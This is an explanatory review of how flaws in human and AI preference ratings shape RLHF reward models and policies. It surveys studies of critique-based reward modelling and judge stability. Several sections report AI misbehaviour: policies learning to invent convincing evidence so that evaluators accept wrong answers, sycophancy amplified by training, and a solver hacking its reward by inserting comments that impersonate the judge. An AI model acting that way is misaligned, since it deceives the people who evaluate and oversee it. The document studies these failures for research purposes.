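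When most raters make the same mistake, collecting more ratings makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 80% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a single rating is wrong 80% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 94% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost certain to be wrong. Checking whether raters agree doesn't expose the mistake, because two raters drawn from this group agree 68% of the time, the same rate as if 80% preferred the right answer.

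The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a persistent shift in the same direction survives averaging even if everyone judges independently. They describe the training signal as a mixture, in which a rater's state at the time affects her choice and the reward model fits the average over all states:

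P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

They are concerned with raters under stress, and they propose a hypothesis and a way to test it but report no data. The formula also applies when the two states are "has not heard the objection" and "has heard it". Suppose 80% of raters prefer A in the first state and 60% in the second, and 5% of the ratings come from people who have heard the objection. Then 79% of all ratings favor A, and the reward gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.32. Even if the objection cut support for A to 40%, more than three-quarters of the ratings would have to come from people who had heard it for B to win. A few such ratings in a large dataset would therefore change very little, unless the developer gave them extra weight.

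*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no quantity of preference data can remove the tendency to reward agreeable answers, because the problem lies in asking people which answer is better. The paper is right that more data won't remove the tendency, but the same question can produce the right order if raters are better informed. In the example above, this happens if a critique persuades more than 37.5% of the flawed answer's supporters. The pessimistic conclusion does hold for mistakes that raters keep after reading a sound critique.

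### Training on swapped labels

To test how bad labels affect reward models, Wu took about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them. He used the result to train reward models based on DeBERTa, a small model with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

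He measured the average reward gap between the winner and the loser in these test pairs. For DeBERTa, the gap halved when he had swapped 16.3% of the labels, and for Gemma, when he had swapped 32.6%. Yet the standard measure, how often the reward model scores the winner higher, hardly changed. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

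The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so halving every score gap leaves it unchanged. In the example with 80% support, swapping about 22% of labels at random would reduce support to 67% and the score gap from 1.39 to 0.69, but the same answer would still score higher.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but individual judgements changed more. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels on 11% of the test pairs. With 30% swapped, it disagreed on 20%. Many of these reversals must have offset one another in the accuracy figure, because some corrected mistakes while others introduced them. The scores also came to depend more on length. When half the labels were swapped, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its reward reached 0.39, so a model that had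 learned nothing about quality still tended to favour longer answers.

The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. When he swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. When he swapped those on the 30% with the largest gaps, most of the signal survived, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 23%. He suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs.

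Finally, Wu tested these reward models in best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of N candidate answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored that pick. With unaltered labels, selection improved this score by 0.335 over picking at random. With half the labels swapped, the improvement was about zero. Even so, the scores from the reward model trained on the swapped labels kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought that selection was working.

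### Why a swapped label is not a stubborn rating

These results measure the effect of swapped labels, which contradict what the rater chose. They don't estimate the damage from ratings that don't respond to argument, because those ratings accurately record choices that the raters stand by.

Random rating errors and mistakes shared by most raters would affect a reward model differently. Random swaps made Wu's models less confident. At a 50% swap rate, the share of test pairs that the models got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, while confident mistakes did not become more common. If most raters shared a mistake, the reward model would instead become confidently wrong, and the average gap might not shrink at all.

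The standard check would not reveal the problem either, because the test ratings come from the same sort of people as the training ratings do. If 80% of raters prefer the friendly, wrong answer, a reward model that agrees with them predicts 80% of the test ratings correctly, while one that prefers the right answer predicts only 20%. Wu's best-of-N test has the same limitation, because its judge learned from the original ratings and would share any mistake that most of the original raters made.

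Ordinary rating software doesn't swap people's choices, so the 91% of swaps that his human participants did not report isn't an estimate of bad labels either. He notes that the dataset probably contained 10–15% noise before he altered anything, so even the models trained on "clean" labels were trained on some noise.

The swaps on close pairs are more like a mistake that raters share, because every pair of a certain kind received the wrong label. The results suggest that mistakes concentrated in one kind of comparison can do more harm than the same number scattered at random. But Wu chose which labels to reverse by the size of the reward gap, whereas raters' real mistakes may follow tone, length or a common misconception. To measure the effect of ratings that argument does not move, researchers would have to train one reward model on people's first choices and another on their choices after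 a sound critique, then compare both with an expert's view.

### What the policy is rewarded for

During its training, the policy earns reward for answers that would make the better first impression. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how this exaggerates a bias in the ratings. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their mathematics applies to any flaw.

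In their idealised version of training, the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for straying from the starting point changes the odds of writing answer A instead of answer B as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Here β (beta) is the strength of the optimisation, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the policy starts out writing A and B equally often, and 80% of raters first prefer the flawed answer A, the formula gives these results:

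| A's supporters who switch after the critique | Raters who still prefer A | Reward gap | How often the policy writes A, β = 1 | How often the policy writes A, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 12% |

With strong optimisation, a flawed answer that 60% of raters prefer makes up 88% of the policy's output. Changing the minds of a quarter of its supporters has made surprisingly little difference.

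The size of the gap matters more when the flaw is rare before training. If the policy writes A only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 raises that to 91% when the gap is 1.39, but only to 7% when it is 0.41. A critique that narrows the gap without reversing the order can therefore still keep a rare flaw from becoming common. If the policy never writes the flawed answer, training has nothing to amplify, which fits Shapira and colleagues' point that optimisation can amplify these biases but does not create them.

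The size of A's lead does not matter in best-of-N selection, which depends only on which answer scores highest. If half of all candidates are like A, a batch of eight contains at least one of them 99.6% of the time, and the reward model then picks one, whether the lead is 1.39 or 0.41.

Real policies write many different answers, so a developer who checks only average rewards could miss a flaw that optimisation would spread. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, a flaw becomes more common if flawed answers have a higher average reward than the rest. Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter most, so the flaw could spread even when correct answers score higher on average, if a few wrong answers are persuasive enough to outscore everything else.

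In computational experiments, the researchers found that rewards were often higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them, which caused the policy to drift in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. That could work for a bias that a developer can name and detect, but nobody can write a penalty for an error that raters haven't noticed.

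### Models that learned to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this with real people. One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write computer programs. Before and after training, the researchers asked people to judge whether the output was correct. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

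Training made people approve of the output more often, but barely made it more correct. The researchers also looked at cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, and counted how often people accepted the wrong output:

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
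| Questions, reward model trained on users' choices between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on programs. But the trained model invented more believable evidence for wrong answers, and its answers contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote for them. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

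As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and people's rate of accepting their wrong outputs rose much less. On the question-answering task, their explanations became unconvincing, since nothing rewarded the models for explaining well. This suggests the misleading arguments came from the reward rather than the training method.

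Nobody showed the evaluators a critique, so we don't know whether their approval would have persisted. Pointing out an invented quotation might have changed many of their minds, because they could have checked the passage for it. But a well-argued answer already contains a defence against critiques. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges corrected fewer of their mistakes when a second adviser defended their answer. Training on first impressions could therefore make wrong answers more attractive and more resistant to critiques, although no one seems to have tested this.

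### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs probably caused much of the result. They inspected the code and found that on the questions, the reward models were never given the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage during training. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passages didn't contain enough to settle the question in 86–88% of cases, so the policy could do little more than guess and then argue for its guess. In the critics' own runs with the original code, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

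They then repeated the training for one of the table's three rows, users' choices between chatbots. This time they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the missing information as part of the design, because people who evaluate AI output often can't check long texts either. The team's first author pointed to earlier debate experiments in which human judges couldn't read the whole story. The critics answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the team had not told readers about the limits. They also accept the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened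 in products trained on users' reactions.

The criticism is strong against the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, because most developers would try to give a reward model the text it needs. It is weaker against the human results, because the critics didn't repeat the study with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that roughly a third of that model's problem descriptions had also been cut short.

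They also say that the missing text entirely explains why reward rose while accuracy fell, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else they changed must have stopped the decline. The policy could still have become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance, and only another human study would show whether it had.

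The disputed set-up is an extreme case compared with stubborn ratings, because its reward model couldn't detect false claims at all, whereas raters like Ines catch some errors and miss others. The two sets of results suggest that a policy learns to give correct answers when the reward distinguishes them from incorrect ones, and has more to gain from sounding correct when it doesn't. A critique would add some of the missing information to the reward if it changed raters' judgments, but would leave the reward unchanged if they ignored it.

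*Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds a similar pattern with other measures. It compares a model before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top score of 5, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, Marketplace, all four kinds also became much more common. The evaluators' scores were first impressions too, so satisfaction might have increased less if someone had pointed out the weasel words before they rated.

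## Can a reward model learn from critiques as well as ratings?

A reward model can learn from critiques, and it usually predicts better when it does. But in the five methods below, the human rating still determines which answer counts as better, and a critique can only help explain that rating.

### Scoring an answer together with its critique

The simplest method is to add the critique to what the reward model reads. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write a one-paragraph critique of each answer in a pair. They pasted each critique after its answer and trained the reward model to score the combined text. The Bradley–Terry formula keeps its form, but the scores now depend on the critiques too:

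P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A + critique of A) − r(B + critique of B))))

When the trained reward model scores a new answer, the same critic writes a critique of it first.

For Ines's pair, the critic might write that Answer A gets boiling points backwards and that Answer B is right but curt. The reward model then only has to learn from other pairs that raters dislike factual errors, instead of needing enough physics to detect the error itself.

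However, the raters never saw the critiques. Ines picked A, so training raises the score of A with the critique "wrong about boiling" relative to B with the critique "right but curt". If most raters miss errors like this, the reward model learns to give such critiques little weight. If raters usually catch the errors that critics describe this way, it learns to give answers with such critiques lower scores, and may then score B above A, even though Ines picked A. Critiques could therefore help a reward model correct some of its raters' mistakes, but only if raters catch similar errors elsewhere.

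Ye and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs, each rated by one person, and tested the results on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly without critiques and with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, for reward models built from three different language models:

| Category | Small model (7B) | Larger model (35B) | Larger model already trained on preferences |
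|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20.1 → 24.5 | 24.9 → 38.3 | 38.6 → 38.0 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions) | 64.3 → 70.0 | 69.3 → 79.6 | 73.9 → 82.5 |
| Safety | 60.0 → 62.7 | 60.0 → 68.8 | 75.1 → 74.1 |
| Reasoning | 54.5 → 75.0 | 71.8 → 85.3 | 90.3 → 87.1 |

The first two models improved in every category, but the third improved only on trick questions. The quality of the critic mattered too. Critiques by a weak model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, lowered the small model's accuracy in three of the four categories, including a drop from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning. The benefit also shrank with more data, and with around 200,000 pairs, critiques by Cohere's Command R+ no longer made much difference to the average score.

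These reward models were also badly undertrained. Every model in the table, with or without critiques, got fewer of the chat pairs right than the 50% expected by chance. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs raised chat accuracy to about 91%. So the claim by Ye and colleagues that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs probably depends on how little data they started with.

Some of the gain may come from the critic passing its own opinion on to a weaker model. To argue against this, the researchers asked Command R+ to score the answers directly from 0 to 10, and its scores put only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs in the right order. But a result that far below chance suggests that most pairs got tied scores, which counted as errors. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the critic knew which answer was better.

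### Critic-RM and its filter

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had the reward model write its own critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each.
2. A filter compares the average scores of the two answers. It keeps the pair only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average.
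3. The same language model either picks the best two critiques of each answer or combines the ten into summaries.
4. A copy of the language model learns to write these critiques. In a second pass through the data, training gradually shifts towards predicting which answer people preferred, given the answers and their critiques.
5. To score a new answer, the finished reward model writes a critique and then bases its score on both texts. It can also write several critiques and average the resulting scores.

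On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with the best two critiques, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same preferences. The safety score improved most, from 83.8% to about 94%, while the score for ordinary chat did not improve.

Critic-RM also seemed to rely less on superficial clues. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the final answers were marked differently in the two sets. When the researchers removed this difference, the standard model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, but Critic-RM's fell by less than one point.

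The filter in step 2 determines what happens when a critic disagrees with a rater. Suppose the ten critiques of Answer A mention the boiling error and give it an average score of 4, while Answer B averages 8. Because Ines preferred A, the filter discards the whole pair and all its critiques, so the reward model isn't trained on her mistake or the correction. Critiques can therefore lead to a rating being removed from the training data, but they can't reverse it.

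This filter makes sense because many model-written critiques are poor. As a judge, Llama 3.1 70B picked the better answer in only 70% of RewardBench's trick questions. When Yu and colleagues removed the filter, accuracy fell, particularly on the trick questions. They also retrained Ye and colleagues' method, which has no such filter, on the same preferences, and it scored only 87.3%.

Discarding disputed pairs can be better than reversing them, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters choose the better answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the critic favours the better answer 75% of the time, whether or not the rater did. Discarding the disputed pairs leaves 600 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.7%. Reversing the 350 disputed labels would correct 150 mistakes but introduce 200 new ones, raising the error rate to 25%. Reversal reduces errors only if the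 critic is right more often than the raters. Models newer than Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, may meet that condition for questions with checkable answers.

The filter works much less well if the critic and the raters make the same mistakes. If the critic agreed with 150 of the 200 wrong labels instead of 50, the filter would keep 600 correct labels and 150 wrong ones, still a 20% error rate. Worse, the reward model would learn to write critiques that justify those mistakes. A confident, friendly tone could mislead both a rater and a critic, so the filter may miss the errors that most need correction.

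### Reasons written by the raters

Raters can also explain their own choices, which avoids relying on a model's account of what is wrong with an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer, marked how much better it was and explained why. Annotators were told to put correctness above formatting and clarity, and to search the internet if they were unsure of a fact.

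The researchers trained a model to write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one, using the annotators' justifications as examples. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench. An otherwise similar model that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0%, so learning the reasons slightly lowered the overall score. The best conventional reward model, which combined helpfulness scores with the strength of people's preferences, reached 94.1%.

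The justifications did help a little on trick questions, raising accuracy from 80.0% to 82.2%. They hurt most on mathematics and code, which differ more from the general conversations in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model may learn why people prefer an answer more effectively from the preferences alone than from people's explanations. They also caution that they had only about 6,800 training pairs and that the justifications followed no fixed format.

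A justification is also limited as a critique because the rater writes it to support a choice she has already made. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people sometimes wrote plausible reasons for an answer they had just rejected. Ines might correctly write that A is clear and friendly, but that would teach a reward model nothing about boiling points.

The dataset also leaves out many of the pairs on which raters disagreed. If two annotators slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the average rounded to zero and the researchers excluded the pair. This rule removed 22% of the pairs, and another filter removed 10% because their ratings were too far apart. These exclusions make the labels more consistent, but they also remove the pairs where hearing an opposing argument might have changed a rater's mind.

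### Rewarding a model for giving the same reasons as people

Copying a person's explanation word for word may be a poor way to learn from it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model for making the same points as people, in any wording. They used HelpSteer3, a later dataset in which experts explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. A second language model checked which points appeared among the reward model's reasons. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the reward model also gives.

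In one example, experts compared two sets of advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. They preferred the second set, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the app. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and praised the emoji. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

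During training, the reward for each judgement was:

reward = match with the human reasons × match with the human verdict

The second term is 1 if the model picks the same answer as people and 0 if it doesn't. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the verdict alone:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
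| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons less like people's. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding the reasons to the reward almost eliminated this flaw and, for the larger of two models, raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, from 75.7% to 82.0%. Rationale consistency, or how closely the model's reasons match people's, rose by 12 points on the kind of data used in training but by only 1.4 points on creative writing.

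A policy trained with the improved reward model scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only version. This suggests that improving a reward model's reasons can improve the policy's answers, even if those reasons still differ from the ones people give.

Rationale consistency measures whether a model's reasons match the human's, not whether they are sound. If Ines wrote only that A was friendly, a model that noticed the boiling error would get no credit for it. Listing that error first would reduce its reward, because the reward is higher when the human reasons are at the top. The experts who annotated HelpSteer3 would probably catch this error, but they will miss others. If the error led the model to choose B when the recorded choice was A, its reward would be zero, however good its argument.

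### Spreading a few human critiques further

Explanations from experts are expensive, so most preference data will have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 to help train on another 48,000 pairs that had only labels. They first trained a helper model to predict which points a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checked each critique written by the reward model against these points and counted how many were correct (m), missing (u) or misstated (e). The quality score was:

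q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that makes three points correctly, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model received a reward of 1 plus a multiple of q if its verdict matched the human label, and 0 if it chose the other answer.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, a reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 69.2% when trained on critiques as well as labels, and 65.9% when trained on labels alone. For a larger model based on Gemma3-12B, the scores were 70.3% and 67.4%. Another method, which rewards rationale consistency, did no better than training on labels alone, but it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Policies trained with the new reward model also did better on three tests of writing and following instructions.

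When every attempt by the reward model disagrees with a pair's label, the method shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or misstated and lets it try again, without revealing the label. If the new verdict matches the label, the new critique replaces the old one and receives a reward. Otherwise, the reward model learns nothing from that pair.

A second attempt makes sense if the label is right, because it gives the model another chance to find the evidence. But suppose every attempt chooses B because A is wrong about boiling, while Ines rated A higher. Training then rewards the second attempt only if it abandons the correct answer. Li and colleagues withhold the label to stop the model from simply switching its choice to match, but they still reward whichever critique supports the rating.

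### What ratings before and after a critique would add

None of these five methods lets a critique change the human label. In the two that give the reward model a model-written critique as input, the model also has to predict the choice of someone who hasn't read that critique. A dataset of ratings taken before and after people read a critique would include choices by people who had seen the same critique as the model.

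Such a dataset would show how much a fault matters to people once they know about it. If a critique about boiling reduced support for A from 80% to 60%, the reward gap would shrink by about one point, as in the earlier example. If a critique of B's typo raised support for A from 80% to 81%, the gap would grow by only 0.06. A reward model could learn from these changes to penalize a factual error more heavily than a typo. Researchers would first have to subtract the re-rating baseline.

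Instead of discarding the 350 disputed pairs in the filter example above, a developer could send them back to the original raters with the critic's argument. Some raters would correct a mistake. Others would keep their choice and could explain why the critique was wrong or unimportant, which would give the reward model examples of critiques that it should ignore.

But ratings before and after a critique don't show whether the critique was sound. In the COVID-19 experiment, an AI adviser talked people out of about half of their right answers. A reward model trained on changes in ratings could learn which critiques persuade people, including false ones. To distinguish sound critiques from unsound ones, the dataset would need some planted faults or expert checks. These would also let researchers test whether the reward model lowers its score more after a sound critique than after an unsound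 one.

A first version could start from the pairs that HelpSteer2-Preference excluded. The 22% with split ratings come to roughly 2,000 pairs, and people have already written reasons on both sides. Researchers could show each rater the reason given by someone who disagreed, as in the *MicroTalk* experiment, and ask them to choose again. This many pairs might be enough to be useful, since Li and colleagues found that even a limited number of human critiques improved their reward models.

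## Do AI judges hold firm or give way, and does debate improve training?

AI judges are language models that rate or compare answers in place of people. They often change their verdicts when challenged, whether or not the challenge is right. Critiques can still improve training if the judge reads them before giving a verdict, at least on mathematics problems.

Developers increasingly use AI judges because people are too slow. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about their work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which makes fast human judgements impractical. Training a policy on an AI judge's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

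AI judges are also easier to study than people. Researchers can get a re-rating baseline with little effort by asking a judge the same question a thousand times. They can also delete the judge's first answer from the conversation before asking again, but they can't make a human rater like Ines forget that she chose Answer A.

### Hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this advantage in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to separate the effect of an earlier choice from the effect of advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then recorded its answer and its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave the two options.

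A second message then reported what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half of the conditions Gemma's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer at these rates:

| Advice | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
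|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | About 12% |
| Agrees with Gemma | 0% | Close to 0% |
| Disagrees with Gemma | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The 12% is the re-rating baseline for a model that can't see its earlier choice, and it follows from the published average of 32.5% across the three rows. Net of the baselines, opposing advice had an effect of about 73 points when the first answer was hidden and 39 points when it was visible. The same model, given the same advice, had a persistence rate of 15% in the first case and 61% in the second.

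Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Someone who knows an adviser's accuracy should switch answers only if that accuracy is higher than their own confidence. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, a person who is 80% sure should keep their answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched when a 70% accurate adviser disagreed, unless it was at least 96% sure. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, Gemma usually switched unless it was at least 77% sure. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

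Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points. This partly offset its overreaction to opposing advice, so its final confidence was closer to the ideal when the answer was visible. A judge can therefore seem appropriately firm because two errors offset each other.

To test whether the result came from Gemma just copying whatever answer it saw, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. But it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the conversation presented that answer as its own.

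Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in GPT-4o. But the advice they used contained a verdict and an accuracy figure without reasons, so the experiment measured deference rather than response to argument.

### False accounts and social pressure

In a test closer to preference ratings, Wu gave 15 AI judges 200 pairs of chatbot answers from the dataset he had used with people. Each judge chose an answer and explained why. Wu then either told the judge that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate, or described its choice correctly and pressed it to switch.

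Nine of the judges accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. People failed to report 91% of swaps, but they had to rely on memory, whereas each judge's original choice was still in the conversation. When the judges gave only their choice, without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges rejected the false account almost every time in both versions.

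Most of the judges could correctly identify their earlier choice, but they gave it up under pressure. Among the 13 with usable results, the median judge abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time.

The preference pairs have no verified right answer, so we can't tell how many of these changes were mistakes. But if pressure alone changes 91% of verdicts, a sound critique can raise that rate by at most nine percentage points. Such a judge would also abandon nearly all of its choices after an unsound critique delivered just as forcefully, so it can hardly be selective about which critiques change its verdict.

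### How nine newer judges respond to pushback

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine newer models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges decided, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe, whether a statement was toxic, and whether a person or an AI had written a text. They either chose between two options or gave a score from 1 to 5. A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

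The paper measures stability in three ways:

- **Mechanical consistency** is whether the verdict stays the same when researchers repeat the question, add a meaningless string of characters or swap the order of two arguments.
- **Single-turn conviction** is whether it survives one challenge.
- **Multi-turn persistence** is whether it survives ten challenges in a row.

Judges changed only 2–9% of their verdicts in the mechanical tests. They changed far more under sustained pressure, though the rate varied widely between tasks:

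| Challenge, over ten turns | Verdicts changed, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 10–45% |
| A counterargument | 2–44% |
| A claim that an expert disagrees | 4–47% |
| A made-up claim that several reviewers disagree | 19–71% |
| All of these in random order | 16–64% |
| Another AI model that adapts its arguments | 62–91% |

The paper's headline range of 25–71% for scripted pushback matches only the results for made-up reviewers on two-way verdicts. The counterargument, which is the closest to a critique, usually changed fewer verdicts. The range for the adaptive persuader is 62–91%, but by the tenth turn, 54.5% of two-way verdicts and 44.5% of scores differed from the original. The higher range probably counts a verdict as changed if any of the three persuader models succeeded.

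An AI judge can give consistent verdicts and still abandon them when challenged. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge in the mechanical tests, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A developer who checks a judge only by asking it the same question twice would miss this tendency to give way.

In the five of six datasets that had correct labels, between 56% and 63% of verdict changes after scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, rising to 70% with the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure usually corrupts verdicts. That is true of overall accuracy, but a selective judge can still lose accuracy if it starts with more right verdicts than wrong ones, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

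Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 items and changes 30 verdicts, 18 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. Then 60% of the changes are harmful, and accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. But the judge abandoned 26% of its right verdicts (18 of 70) and 40% of its wrong ones (12 of 30), so its selectivity is 14 points. If the judge had been right on only 50 items, with the same changes, it would have given up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The Meta team chose borderline items, so starting accuracy may have been quite low.

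That choice also inflated the rates of change. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader succeeded about as often. The team didn't run the same tests on people, so we can't say whether AI judges give way more easily than human raters.

Disagreement among the nine judges before anyone challenged them was the best predictor of which verdicts would change. Its average rank correlation with verdict changes was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for whether a judge repeated its own verdict. A developer could therefore identify the least stable ratings by polling several models, without arguing with any of them.

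### Training an answer to survive a critique

A developer can show an AI judge the critique before its first verdict, so the judge doesn't have to revise one. Training on debates works this way. Early attempts to train models as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement.

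Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, asked whether debate also helps the policy. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which let them measure the hacking, but they kept those answers out of the debate training. One round of training works as follows:

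1. The policy, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a problem.
2. The same policy, now with instructions to act as a critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
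5. Training adjusts the policy to earn more in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

At deployment, the developer keeps only the first answer. The critiques exist to make the reward more accurate, so users never see them.

The researchers compared this with a policy trained on the judge's verdicts without critiques, and with one trained on the correct answers. The best accuracy each reached on new problems was:

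| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but this was only two percentage points. The more useful result is that, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

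With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts went on matching the truth for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and stop there.

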